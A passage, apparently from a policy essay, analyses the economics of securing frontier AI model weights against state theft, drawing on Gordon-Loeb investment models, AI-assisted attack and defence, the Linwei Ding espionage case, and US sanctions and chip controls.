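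The pessimists' examples are also weak evidence about p. Stuxnet shows that a state can defeat a well-guarded target, but states do not announce their failures, so a list of famous successes cannot show how often such operations fail. Many of RAND's interviewees also said that the public never learned of most of the top-level state attacks they knew about. In the illustrative case, a state is deterred if it expects to fail more than 85% of the time, so deterrence does not require perfect security.

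Brundage's goal is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. That would deter a thief that could train an equal model just as quickly, because the weights would be worth no more to it than the cost of training. But a state without enough chips cannot recreate the model in the time available at any price, so V, the value of the weights to that state, could be higher than the developer's training bill. The developer would need to compare the cost of theft with V instead of the cost of training.

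### How AI helps attackers and defenders

AI is already reducing the labour that attacks require. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, although only a few intrusions succeeded. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution unfounded.

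A year later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* warned that attackers using AI can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If so, developers can no longer assume that criminals will lack the technical skills of attackers in RAND's higher classes. States would still have advantages that AI does not give criminal groups, such as spies, legal cover and access to communications networks.

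In December 2026, US officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China probably used an AI tool called Artex in recent breaches of government systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* describes Artex as open-source software that automates the stages of an intrusion. In a November alert, the FBI said intruders using Artex had sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI did not link Artex to the agency breaches in that alert or blame China, which denies involvement. One of the breached systems belonged to the CIA, but it was unclassified, and investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

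Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that a Chinese engineer released the tool for defensive use, and that it tries many known flaws that organisations have not yet fixed. Level 3 already requires very frequent software updates, so an AI developer at that level should be less exposed to Artex than an organisation that updates slowly. The episode is stronger evidence that AI lowers the cost of routine attacks than that it would help a state reach isolated weights.

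Cheaper attacks also lower the threshold for deterrence. If AI halved the illustrative state's cost of attacking state-resistant security, from $150 million to $75 million, the threshold would fall from 15% to 7.5%. An attack with a 10% chance of success would then be worthwhile, with an expected gain of $25 million.

Defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in their own systems and to detect intruders. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which both sides invest in it. The chance of a breach is

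q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

where q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI. The factor h starts at 1 and grows as the attacker invests. On the other side, d is the amount of defensive AI, s is the quality of the warning signals it works with, and δ is how effective each unit is. The attacker's investment also reduces δ, because the attacker directs its AI against the defences it finds. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

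Strong security in the illustrative case gives q₀ = 0.2. If the developer adds AI defences for which δds = 1.25, the state's chance of success falls to 10%. Suppose the state also invests in AI, without changing the total cost of its operation. If the investment only strengthens the state's attacks, with h = 1.5, the chance rises to 14%. If it only halves δ, the chance rises to 13%. Both are below the 15% threshold. But the two effects together raise the chance to 19%, so the state can again expect a gain, now about $38 million.

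Bono measures the balance between the two sides with an arms race ratio, the effect on q of slightly more attacking AI divided by the effect of slightly more defensive AI:

R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ

The primes mark how fast h and δ change as the attacker invests. The first term reflects stronger attacks and the second weaker defences. When R is below 1, an extra unit of AI helps the defender more than the attacker. More defensive AI always lowers q if the attacker's investment stays the same, but it also raises R, partly because it gives the attacker more defences to undermine. An early advantage can therefore shrink as the defender spends more. Bono does not estimate R from data, so the model cannot be used to tell which side AI currently favours.

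The model also covers defenders with many systems to protect. As the number of systems grows, the defence of each becomes negligible if a warning from one does nothing to help protect the others, but the number does not matter if every warning helps protect all of them equally. Bono therefore argues that sharing warnings can be worth more than buying further defences, and that organisations should share them with one another because an attacker's campaign may be visible only across several victims. He has not formally derived this for competing defenders. Shared warnings cannot stop an initial breach through a compromised supplier, although they can help detect what the attacker does next. A developer can reduce the problem on its own by following RAND's advice to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

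## How much developers spend, and how much would be worth spending

No leading AI developer appears to publish what it spends on protecting its weights, or how many people it employs to do so. The best public indication of the effort involved is RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which covers level 3 on RAND's scale. It sets out 262 controls, adapted from US government security standards, that address 31 of the most feasible ways to attack. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. Nobody has published a comparable timetable with prices for levels 4 and 5.

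Figures from other industries are a poor guide to how much AI developers should spend on security. IBM put the average cost of a data breach at nearly $5 million in 2024 (as cited in Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*). The theft of a frontier model could cost its developer a hundred times as much, so a budget copied from an ordinary company would probably be too small. Economists instead start from the loss a company wants to avoid.

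### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much to spend on security in 2002. It uses three quantities: the chance that someone attacks (t), the chance that an attack succeeds against the current defences (v), and the loss if one succeeds (λ). A company that spends nothing more on security has an expected loss of vtλ. If it spends a further amount z, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), which corresponds to p in the thief's decision rule.

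Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar lowers the chance of success by less than the dollar before it. The net benefit of spending z is the reduction in the expected loss minus the money spent:

[v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z

This is highest at the budget z\* where

−S′(z\*, v) × tλ = 1.

Here S′, which is negative, is the change in the chance of success per extra dollar spent. The company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

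The size of that budget depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb worked it out for two classes of function,

S = v / (az + 1)^b and S = v^(az + 1),

where a and b determine how quickly spending takes effect. In both classes the best budget is always less than vtλ / e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

Two mathematicians, Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov, later showed independently that the cap holds for a much wider range of functions, as Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, explain. It is enough that no dollar lowers the chance of success by a larger percentage than the dollar before it. The reason takes only a few lines. Let k be the rate, in proportional terms, at which the last dollar of the best budget lowers the chance. Every earlier dollar lowered it at least as fast, so S(z\*, v) is at most v × e^(−kz\*).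 The condition for the best budget can also be written as k × S(z\*, v) × tλ = 1. Multiplying both sides by z\* and putting in the limit on S gives

z\* ≤ kz\* × e^(−kz\*) × vtλ.

An expression of the form x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, so z\* cannot exceed vtλ / e.

In the illustrative case, suppose that losing the weights would cost the developer $800 million. Under ordinary security the state is sure to try and has a 60% chance of success, so the developer's expected loss is $480 million and the cap is about $177 million. The best budget may be well below the cap. For example, suppose that S = v / (az + 1), with z in millions of dollars and a = 1/75. Spending $150 million then lowers the chance from 60% to 20%, the figure assumed earlier for strong security. The best budget on this curve satisfies

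(az\* + 1)² = a × vtλ = 480 / 75 = 6.4,

which gives about $115 million and leaves the state with a 24% chance.

In the model, the best amount to spend can also be zero. Lelarge's *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that this can happen when a system is already very secure or when it is very vulnerable. In the second of Gordon and Loeb's classes, for instance, if a system is certain to be breached (v = 1), no amount of spending makes a breach less likely. By the same logic, a developer that agreed with the security experts who think no system can hinder a top-priority state operation would have no reason to pay for protection against one.

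### Exceptions to the 37% cap

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the cap holds for every function that meets their assumptions. In 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that it does not. He considered a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed sum B:

S = v × (1 − z/B)^k for spending below B, and zero from B upwards.

Depending on B, the best budget can be as large as ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. That is 44% when k is 3, and it approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions rule out lower values of k, but only because they include a smoothness requirement that Willemson considers unnecessary. Without that requirement, k can fall towards 1 and the best budget can approach the whole expected loss. Willemson also showed how to adjust the function so that the risk never quite reaches zero,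 which satisfies the original assumptions without changing the 50% result.

Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. That assumption is doubtful for model weights. RAND's warning about gaps implies that a developer may get little protection from a set of measures until it has bought the last one, so the last dollars spent may add the most protection.

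Even in these exceptions, the best budget is never more than the expected loss. The illustrative developer would therefore spend at most $480 million to avoid its own losses, whatever the shape of the curve.

Callegaro and colleagues relax a different assumption, that the company sets its budget once. In their model, defences lose value at a rate ρ each year, so keeping them at level H costs ρ × H a year. If $550 million of defences lost a fifth of their value annually, their upkeep would cost $110 million a year. Attacks in the model also come in clusters, because each one makes another more likely for a while. In their simulations, a company that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does significantly better than one with a fixed budget. They had in mind organisations that face very many attacks, so the result applies more to routine intrusions than to a state's rare attempts on the weights.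 They also assume that attackers keep coming however strong the defences are.

### When the thief reacts to the defences

A state that weighs gains against costs will change its plans as the defences improve. Ebel and Mitra add such an attacker to the Gordon-Loeb model, borrowing from a Cold War model of weapons deployment that researchers at RAND posed around 1951. The attacker chooses how many attempts to make, y. Each attempt costs C and has an independent chance s of success, so the attacker's expected gain is

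V × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − C × y.

It makes no attempt if s is at or below 1 − e^(−C/V), which is 13.9% with the illustrative figures of $1,000 million for V and $150 million for C. This threshold is slightly lower than the earlier 15% because Ebel and Mitra allow fractions of an attempt, which represent smaller efforts. The table applies their formulas to these figures, with the same cost per attempt throughout.

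| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the state makes | Overall chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 84% |
| 33% | 2.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 1.8 | 33% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 13.9% | 0 | 0% |

Better defences at first make the state try harder, because it needs more attempts to get in. Its effort peaks when each attempt has about a one-in-three chance of success, then falls to zero as defences improve further. Close to that point, lowering the chance per attempt by one percentage point lowers the overall chance of theft by almost eight points. When the chance per attempt is 60%, the same improvement lowers the overall chance by less than half a point. A developer that raises its budget gradually, checking the benefit of each increase, might therefore stop long before it reaches the level where extra spending helps most.

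Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best choice is always one of three: spend just enough to deter the attacker completely, spend a smaller amount that leaves some attacks worthwhile, or spend nothing. The more the defender stands to lose relative to the attacker's gain, the stronger the case for complete deterrence. The best budgets are generally well above those in the original Gordon-Loeb model. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender knows the attacker's gain and costs, but a real developer has to guess them, so it cannot be sure whether complete deterrence is its best choice.

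A developer that falls just short of state-resistant security can lose most of the benefit of its spending. Suppose a state will make at most one attempt, and moving from strong to state-resistant security would cost the illustrative developer $400 million. If the developer leaves out one measure to save $50 million, the state has a 16% chance of success instead of 10%. The state's expected gain is then $160 million against a cost of $150 million, so it still tries. The developer has spent $350 million to lower the chance of theft from 20% to 16%, which reduces its expected loss by only $32 million. Spending the other $50 million would have deterred the attempt and reduced the expected loss by another $128 million.

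### What the developer would pay, and what society would

The developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. Other companies and governments may face attacks by hackers who use the stolen model, and the developer's own country may lose a military advantage. Suppose that in the illustrative case these losses and the developer's $800 million total $5 billion.

| Illustrative figures, $ million | Cost | Saving to the developer | Saving to society |
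|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary to strong security (chance of theft falls from 60% to 20%) | 150 | 320 | 2,000 |
| From strong to state-resistant security (chance falls from 20% to zero) | 400 | 160 | 1,000 |

Strong security is a good investment for the developer, which saves $320 million by spending $150 million. State-resistant security would save the developer another $160 million but cost $400 million. It would still be worth buying from society's point of view, because it would save society $1,000 million.

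The 37% cap leads to the same conclusion. The developer's cap is about $177 million, which is enough for strong security but not for both steps, which cost $550 million. Society's expected loss under ordinary security is $3,000 million, so its cap is about $1,104 million, enough for both steps. Willemson found exceptions to the cap, but they don't justify both steps for the developer, because $550 million is more than its entire expected loss.

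Arnold rejects the view that AI companies already have strong incentives to act responsibly because they want to avoid technical disasters and Chinese domination. In this example, the incentives are strong enough for the developer to protect itself against ordinary criminals and make theft harder for a state, but too weak for it to spend enough to deter the state. The case for government action therefore depends on how large the losses to others are. Nobody has measured those losses, and the $5,000 million figure is invented.

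### Why developers spend too little

Private and social losses also differ in other industries. The White House Council of Economic Advisers argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that this gap may lead even rational companies to invest less in cybersecurity than would be best for society. Tsoy (2026) finds a similar problem in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which models an AI developer that supplies several competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on making its model safe because it cannot charge its customers for the full benefit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice from a chatbot, but his formula for their cost has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's two classes.

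Gupta notes that the isolation and access limits of the higher security levels could also delay model development. Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, warned of a real economic cost, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the Financial Times report on the companies' defences.

Suppose state-resistant security delays the illustrative developer's next model by a month, and the delay reduces its profit by $200 million. The developer's total cost then rises from $400 million to $600 million. The cost to society may rise by much less, because customers who do not want to wait can buy from another company in the same country. Delay therefore discourages the developer more than it should.

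A developer's security spending does less good if its competitors do not spend too. If several developers have equally good models, a state that fails to steal one can try another. Suppose three such developers all have strong security and the state tries each in turn until it succeeds. If the models keep their value in the meantime, the state has a 49% chance of obtaining one. If one developer moves to state-resistant security, the chance falls to 36%, which saves society $640 million. Once two have done so, the third developer's move reduces the chance from 20% to zero and saves $1,000 million.

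The benefit of each developer's spending depends on what the others do. If a developer loses its $800 million whenever the state obtains any of the three models, acting alone saves it only about $100 million. It would also bear costs and delays that its competitors would not.

Finally, developers do not know how likely a state is to attack them. The calculations so far have assumed that a state will certainly attack if it expects to gain. A developer that thought the chance was below 47% would not even buy strong security, because it would expect to save less than the $150 million cost. Rosen argued that the companies need access to the government's classified threat assessments. These assessments could also show a developer that it was in less danger than it feared, so sharing them would help developers decide how much to spend but would not always lead them to spend more.

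### Commitments, legal requirements and public money

A company's own commitments are the quickest remedy, but the company can change them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025 and rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer pledges to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Competition discourages such pauses because a developer that stops to improve its security may fall behind. Publishing a weakness in a risk report, as Anthropic did in August 2026, informs customers and governments but doesn't fund the repair.

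Laws that require only disclosure have the same limitation. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal standard requiring developers to disclose their safety evaluations and plans for reducing risks. According to Arnold, Amodei presented it as an easy step because it would write into law what many major developers already do. Such a rule may stop developers from abandoning those practices, but it gives them little reason to spend more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but does not prescribe a level of protection. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the act itself does not specify which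 attackers those defences must withstand.

A binding minimum security standard could close the gap. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more." A rule that applied to all leading developers at once would keep those that comply from falling behind those that do not. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards increase spending on safety, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive a developer out of the market. In the illustrative case, requiring the developer to move from strong to state-resistant security would leave society $600 million better off and the developer $240 million worse off.

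Where regulators set the minimum matters as much as whether they set one. A rule that required slightly too little security to deter a state, as in the example of the missing measure, would make the developer spend $350 million to save society $200 million. If regulators can't require enough to deter a state, they may do better to require only strong security. Level 3 would be the easiest to enforce, since RAND has already turned it into a list of controls that an inspector can check.

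Governments could instead make a developer liable for the losses a theft causes others. The developer would then have a reason to find the cheapest protection itself, but it would pay only if the theft came to light. Suppose 30% of successful thefts do. With strong security, the illustrative developer would expect to pay 0.2 × 0.3 × $4,200 million = $252 million less in damages. Adding the $160 million it would save on its own losses gives $412 million, just enough to justify the $400 million step. Liability would also give a developer a strong reason to hide any theft it discovered.

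A subsidy avoids that problem and does not drive developers out of the market. It would have to cover at least $240 million of the illustrative $400 million, the part the developer would not recover through lower losses. The government would need to direct the money at measures the developer would not otherwise buy, since a general security subsidy would partly pay for protection that is already profitable. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Experts consulted for the report ranked partnerships between governments and AI companies sixth among the most important priorities for AI security. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the report for bias.

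Governments can also provide part of the protection. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Their argument is most persuasive for things that developers cannot buy, such as classified intelligence and background checks that draw on government records. If public agencies supplied $250 million worth of the measures in the illustrative case, the developer would pay only $150 million for the rest. Doing so would save it $160 million, giving it a reason to complete the work without a legal requirement.

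Public provision and subsidies take time to arrange, on top of the years needed to prepare level 5 security. A government that waits until a model is valuable enough to attract a top-priority operation will probably be too late to protect it. To protect the model in time, a government would have to start paying while the size of the potential loss was still uncertain, and it might spend some of the money unnecessarily.

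## What prosecutions and sanctions add

Governments can reinforce a developer's security by raising the expected penalty (E). Threatening punishment requires no new data centres or chips and costs the developer little, but how much it raises E depends on who the thief is.

### Becker's model of crime

The decision rule descends from *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an article by the economist Gary Becker. He wrote the value of a crime to the offender as

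r × U(Y − F) + (1 − r) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the crime, r is the chance of punishment, F is the loss that the punishment causes, and U is the value the offender places on each outcome. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − r × F, so the expected penalty is

E = r × F.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of punishment deters exactly as much as doubling its size. Doubling the size deters more than doubling the chance if the offender dislikes risk, and less if the offender enjoys it. Becker also pointed out that catching offenders is expensive while collecting a fine is cheap. A government could therefore save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, provided they have enough to lose.

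Foreign courts and sanctions can reach much more of what a firm that sells abroad has than of what an intelligence service has, so the same threat usually means a larger F for the firm. Punishing a state may still hurt it through trade or diplomacy, but the officials who order the theft may never feel that harm.

In the illustrative case, the state expected to gain $50 million from stealing the released model under strong security, before any penalty. Suppose a firm borrows the state's operators, values the model as highly as the state does and expects the same gain.

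| Illustrative figures, $ million | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain before penalties | +50 | +50 |
| Chance of punishment (r) | 30% | 30% |
| Loss if punished (F) | 300 | 50 |
| Expected penalty (r × F) | 90 | 15 |
| Net expected gain | −40 | +35 |

The threat deters the firm but not the state. At a 30% chance of punishment, the punishment would have to cost the state more than $167 million to deter it. With the 25% chance of a $200 million loss assumed in the first version of the example, the state would break even in this one.

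Punishment deters the firm only because strong security has already removed most of the firm's expected gain from theft. Under ordinary security, the firm would expect to gain $550 million, so the same penalty would still leave it $460 million ahead.

A heavier fine cannot always make up for a low chance of punishment. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter the firm. But if the United States and its allies could reach only $300 million of the firm's assets, it would lose no more than that, even if a court fined it $3 billion.

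### The Economic Espionage Act

The main American statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison for each count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it.

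An organisation that commits economic espionage faces a maximum fine of $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is larger, and that value includes the research costs the organisation avoided. A firm that stole the illustrative developer's weights, which cost $1 billion to train, might face a fine of up to $3 billion. Weights should qualify as a trade secret because the developer keeps them confidential and that confidentiality makes them valuable. Distillation fits the law less easily, since it uses answers that the developer sells to its customers.

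The maximum penalties are large enough to deter a firm, but prosecutors need a defendant they can bring to court and punish. In July 2026, after 15 years, the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department cannot bring the charges again.

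Prosecutors have sometimes done better against individuals in the United States. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2024) upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI technology concerns Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took technical documents but no model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says that he copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

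During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023, he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google identity card so he would seem to be at the office while he was in China.

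A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files. Ding applied to the talent programme months after the last upload on which the charges rested. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News, but prosecutors still had to prove what Ding knew or intended at the time.

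The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. A firm that stole weights with its government's tacit approval could benefit from the same distinction, because such approval leaves few of the messages or payments that prosecutors usually rely on. The Justice Department is appealing the decision overturning the espionage convictions.

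Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison, arguing that a severe sentence would deter others in Silicon Valley, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September, Judge Chhabria imposed one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that the prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. Federal sentencing guidelines tie punishment for theft largely to financial loss, which is hard to prove when the owner still has the original. For model weights, the known cost of training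 might make the loss easier to prove.

More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence, and such delays weaken deterrence. If the illustrative firm discounts future losses by 20% a year, a $300 million penalty four years away counts as about $145 million today. The expected penalty falls from $90 million to $43 million, so the firm expects to gain $7 million from the theft.

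The threat of prison can deter an employee even when the state behind the theft can't be prosecuted, but it may add little to the state's costs. Suppose an employee faces a 30% chance of conviction and would want $2 million for each year in prison. The prospect of a one-year sentence adds $0.6 million to the bribe the state must pay, and the prospect of 70 months adds $3.5 million. Neither amount matters much to a state that expects to gain $50 million from the theft. Long sentences would help more if they persuaded most employees to refuse a bribe of any size.

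### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

States have sometimes changed their behaviour after threats. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The previous year, American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies, and in the weeks before the agreement Washington was considering sanctions on Chinese firms.

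In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. The number of networks they broke into fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the fall had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused all of it.

FireEye gave several explanations for the fall in intrusions. The indictments, the threat of sanctions and public exposure of Chinese operations may have made hacking politically riskier. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably stopped some military hackers from working for companies on the side. The remaining groups may have become more selective or better at hiding, in which case intrusions fell by less than the detected number did. Another security company, CrowdStrike,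 reported Chinese attempts to hack seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies within about three weeks of the agreement.

Whatever caused the decline, it did not last. In 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement, and prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign carried out in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Threats may still influence a state. The 2015 threat raised F, in Becker's terms, because it was to Chinese companies and an important summit, which mattered more to Beijing than criminal charges against officers who would never stand trial.

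The agreement would bar a state from stealing a model's weights and giving them to one of its companies, but not from stealing them for its intelligence service, because the agreement did not cover spying for national security.

### American measures in 2026

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation* noted that the accusation came a month before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The White House also committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web.

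The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, proposed in Congress the same month, would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, and consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency powers law. The House select committee on China went further and recommended treating such copying as industrial espionage and referring cases to prosecutors, The Straits Times reported. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen also called for blacklisting the developers implicated in distillation.

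The accusations grew more specific in July, when a senior White House official said the Chinese developer Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot attributes K3's gains to architectural changes. Neither this accusation nor those against six Chinese companies in September seem to have led to prosecution or sanctions for distillation. A further bill, introduced in October, would create voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. The House referred it to a committee (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

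On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions over the Ding case on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreign parties that knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Treasury notice, the measures block a sanctioned company's property, prohibit most transactions with it and restrict loans from US banks.

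The government had first used this law in February, against a Russian company that trades in hacking tools. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) explains that an employee of an American defence contractor had stolen eight such tools. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* argues that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas. Sanctions can reach such parties without a trial, so they are faster and raise r for a firm that would never appear in an American court.

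Imposing sanctions without a trial also makes mistakes more likely. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Punishing innocent firms weakens deterrence, because a firm compares its risk of punishment if it steals with its risk if it doesn't. If an innocent firm already faced a 15% chance of the $300 million penalty, stealing would add only 15 percentage points. That would add $45 million to the expected penalty, so the firm in the example would again expect to gain $5 million from theft.

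A firm already under sanctions also has less to lose. The Commerce Department blacklisted the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Zhipu and other developers of distillation.

The measure with the largest visible effect may be a limit on access to computing power, which does not punish copying. In November, the Commerce Department tightened its control of American AI chips in data centres abroad, Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule restricts the large-scale computing power that Chinese companies can rent from certain foreign data centres. Some operators already serving such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and the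 department will decide case by case.

A source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The same report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, says Zhipu's next flagship model is already late, partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation, which is a form of denial rather than punishment.

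The chip rule applies to companies based in China whether or not they have copied anything, so avoiding theft does not exempt a firm. The rule may also make weights more valuable to steal. If it made the illustrative state wait nine months instead of six for an equal model of its own, the value of the stolen weights would rise from $1,000 million to $1,600 million, and the expected gain under strong security, before penalties, would rise from $50 million to $170 million. If the rule also left the state with enough chips for only 25% of its desired use instead of 40%, the value would fall back to $1,000 million.

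### Attribution and retaliation

The 30% chance of punishment in the illustrative case could come from a 75% chance of detection, an 80% chance of attribution and a 50% chance of action. If the chance of attribution fell by half, to 40%, the chance of punishment would fall to 15%, and the firm would expect to gain $5 million instead of losing $40 million.

AI may be making attribution harder. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that investigated could not determine which model the attackers used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a culprit. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers also leave no records with an AI company.

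Investigators sometimes trace a campaign to a state. In August 2026, the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to hackers who worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. Lee writes that the group had been active since May 2018, about eight years before the seizure. A state that expected a similar delay would have little reason to fear punishment for stealing a model that keeps its value for only six months.

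Even a government that is certain who stole the weights may decide not to act because it fears retaliation. China's commerce ministry called the October sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Under its own sanctions law, China listed 113 parties in 2024 and 39 in 2025. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) describes China's use of the law so far as cautious and mostly aimed at defence companies that sell no civilian products in China. Retaliation would cost the United States much more if China targeted companies with large sales in China.

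Governments can also use sanctions to bargain. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, China suspended its measures against five of the listed parties. If a state expects Washington to trade away its own penalties in the same way, it will estimate a lower F. Harsher responses, such as sabotaging the thief's data centres, might hurt a state more but also carry a greater risk of escalation.

### The cost to recruitment

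Investigations can also drive away people whom developers need. In 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative to counter economic espionage and other threats it linked to the Chinese government. *MIT Technology Review* found in 2021 that only about a quarter of the programme's 77 known cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Many later cases concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose ties to China. The department ended the programme in 2022.

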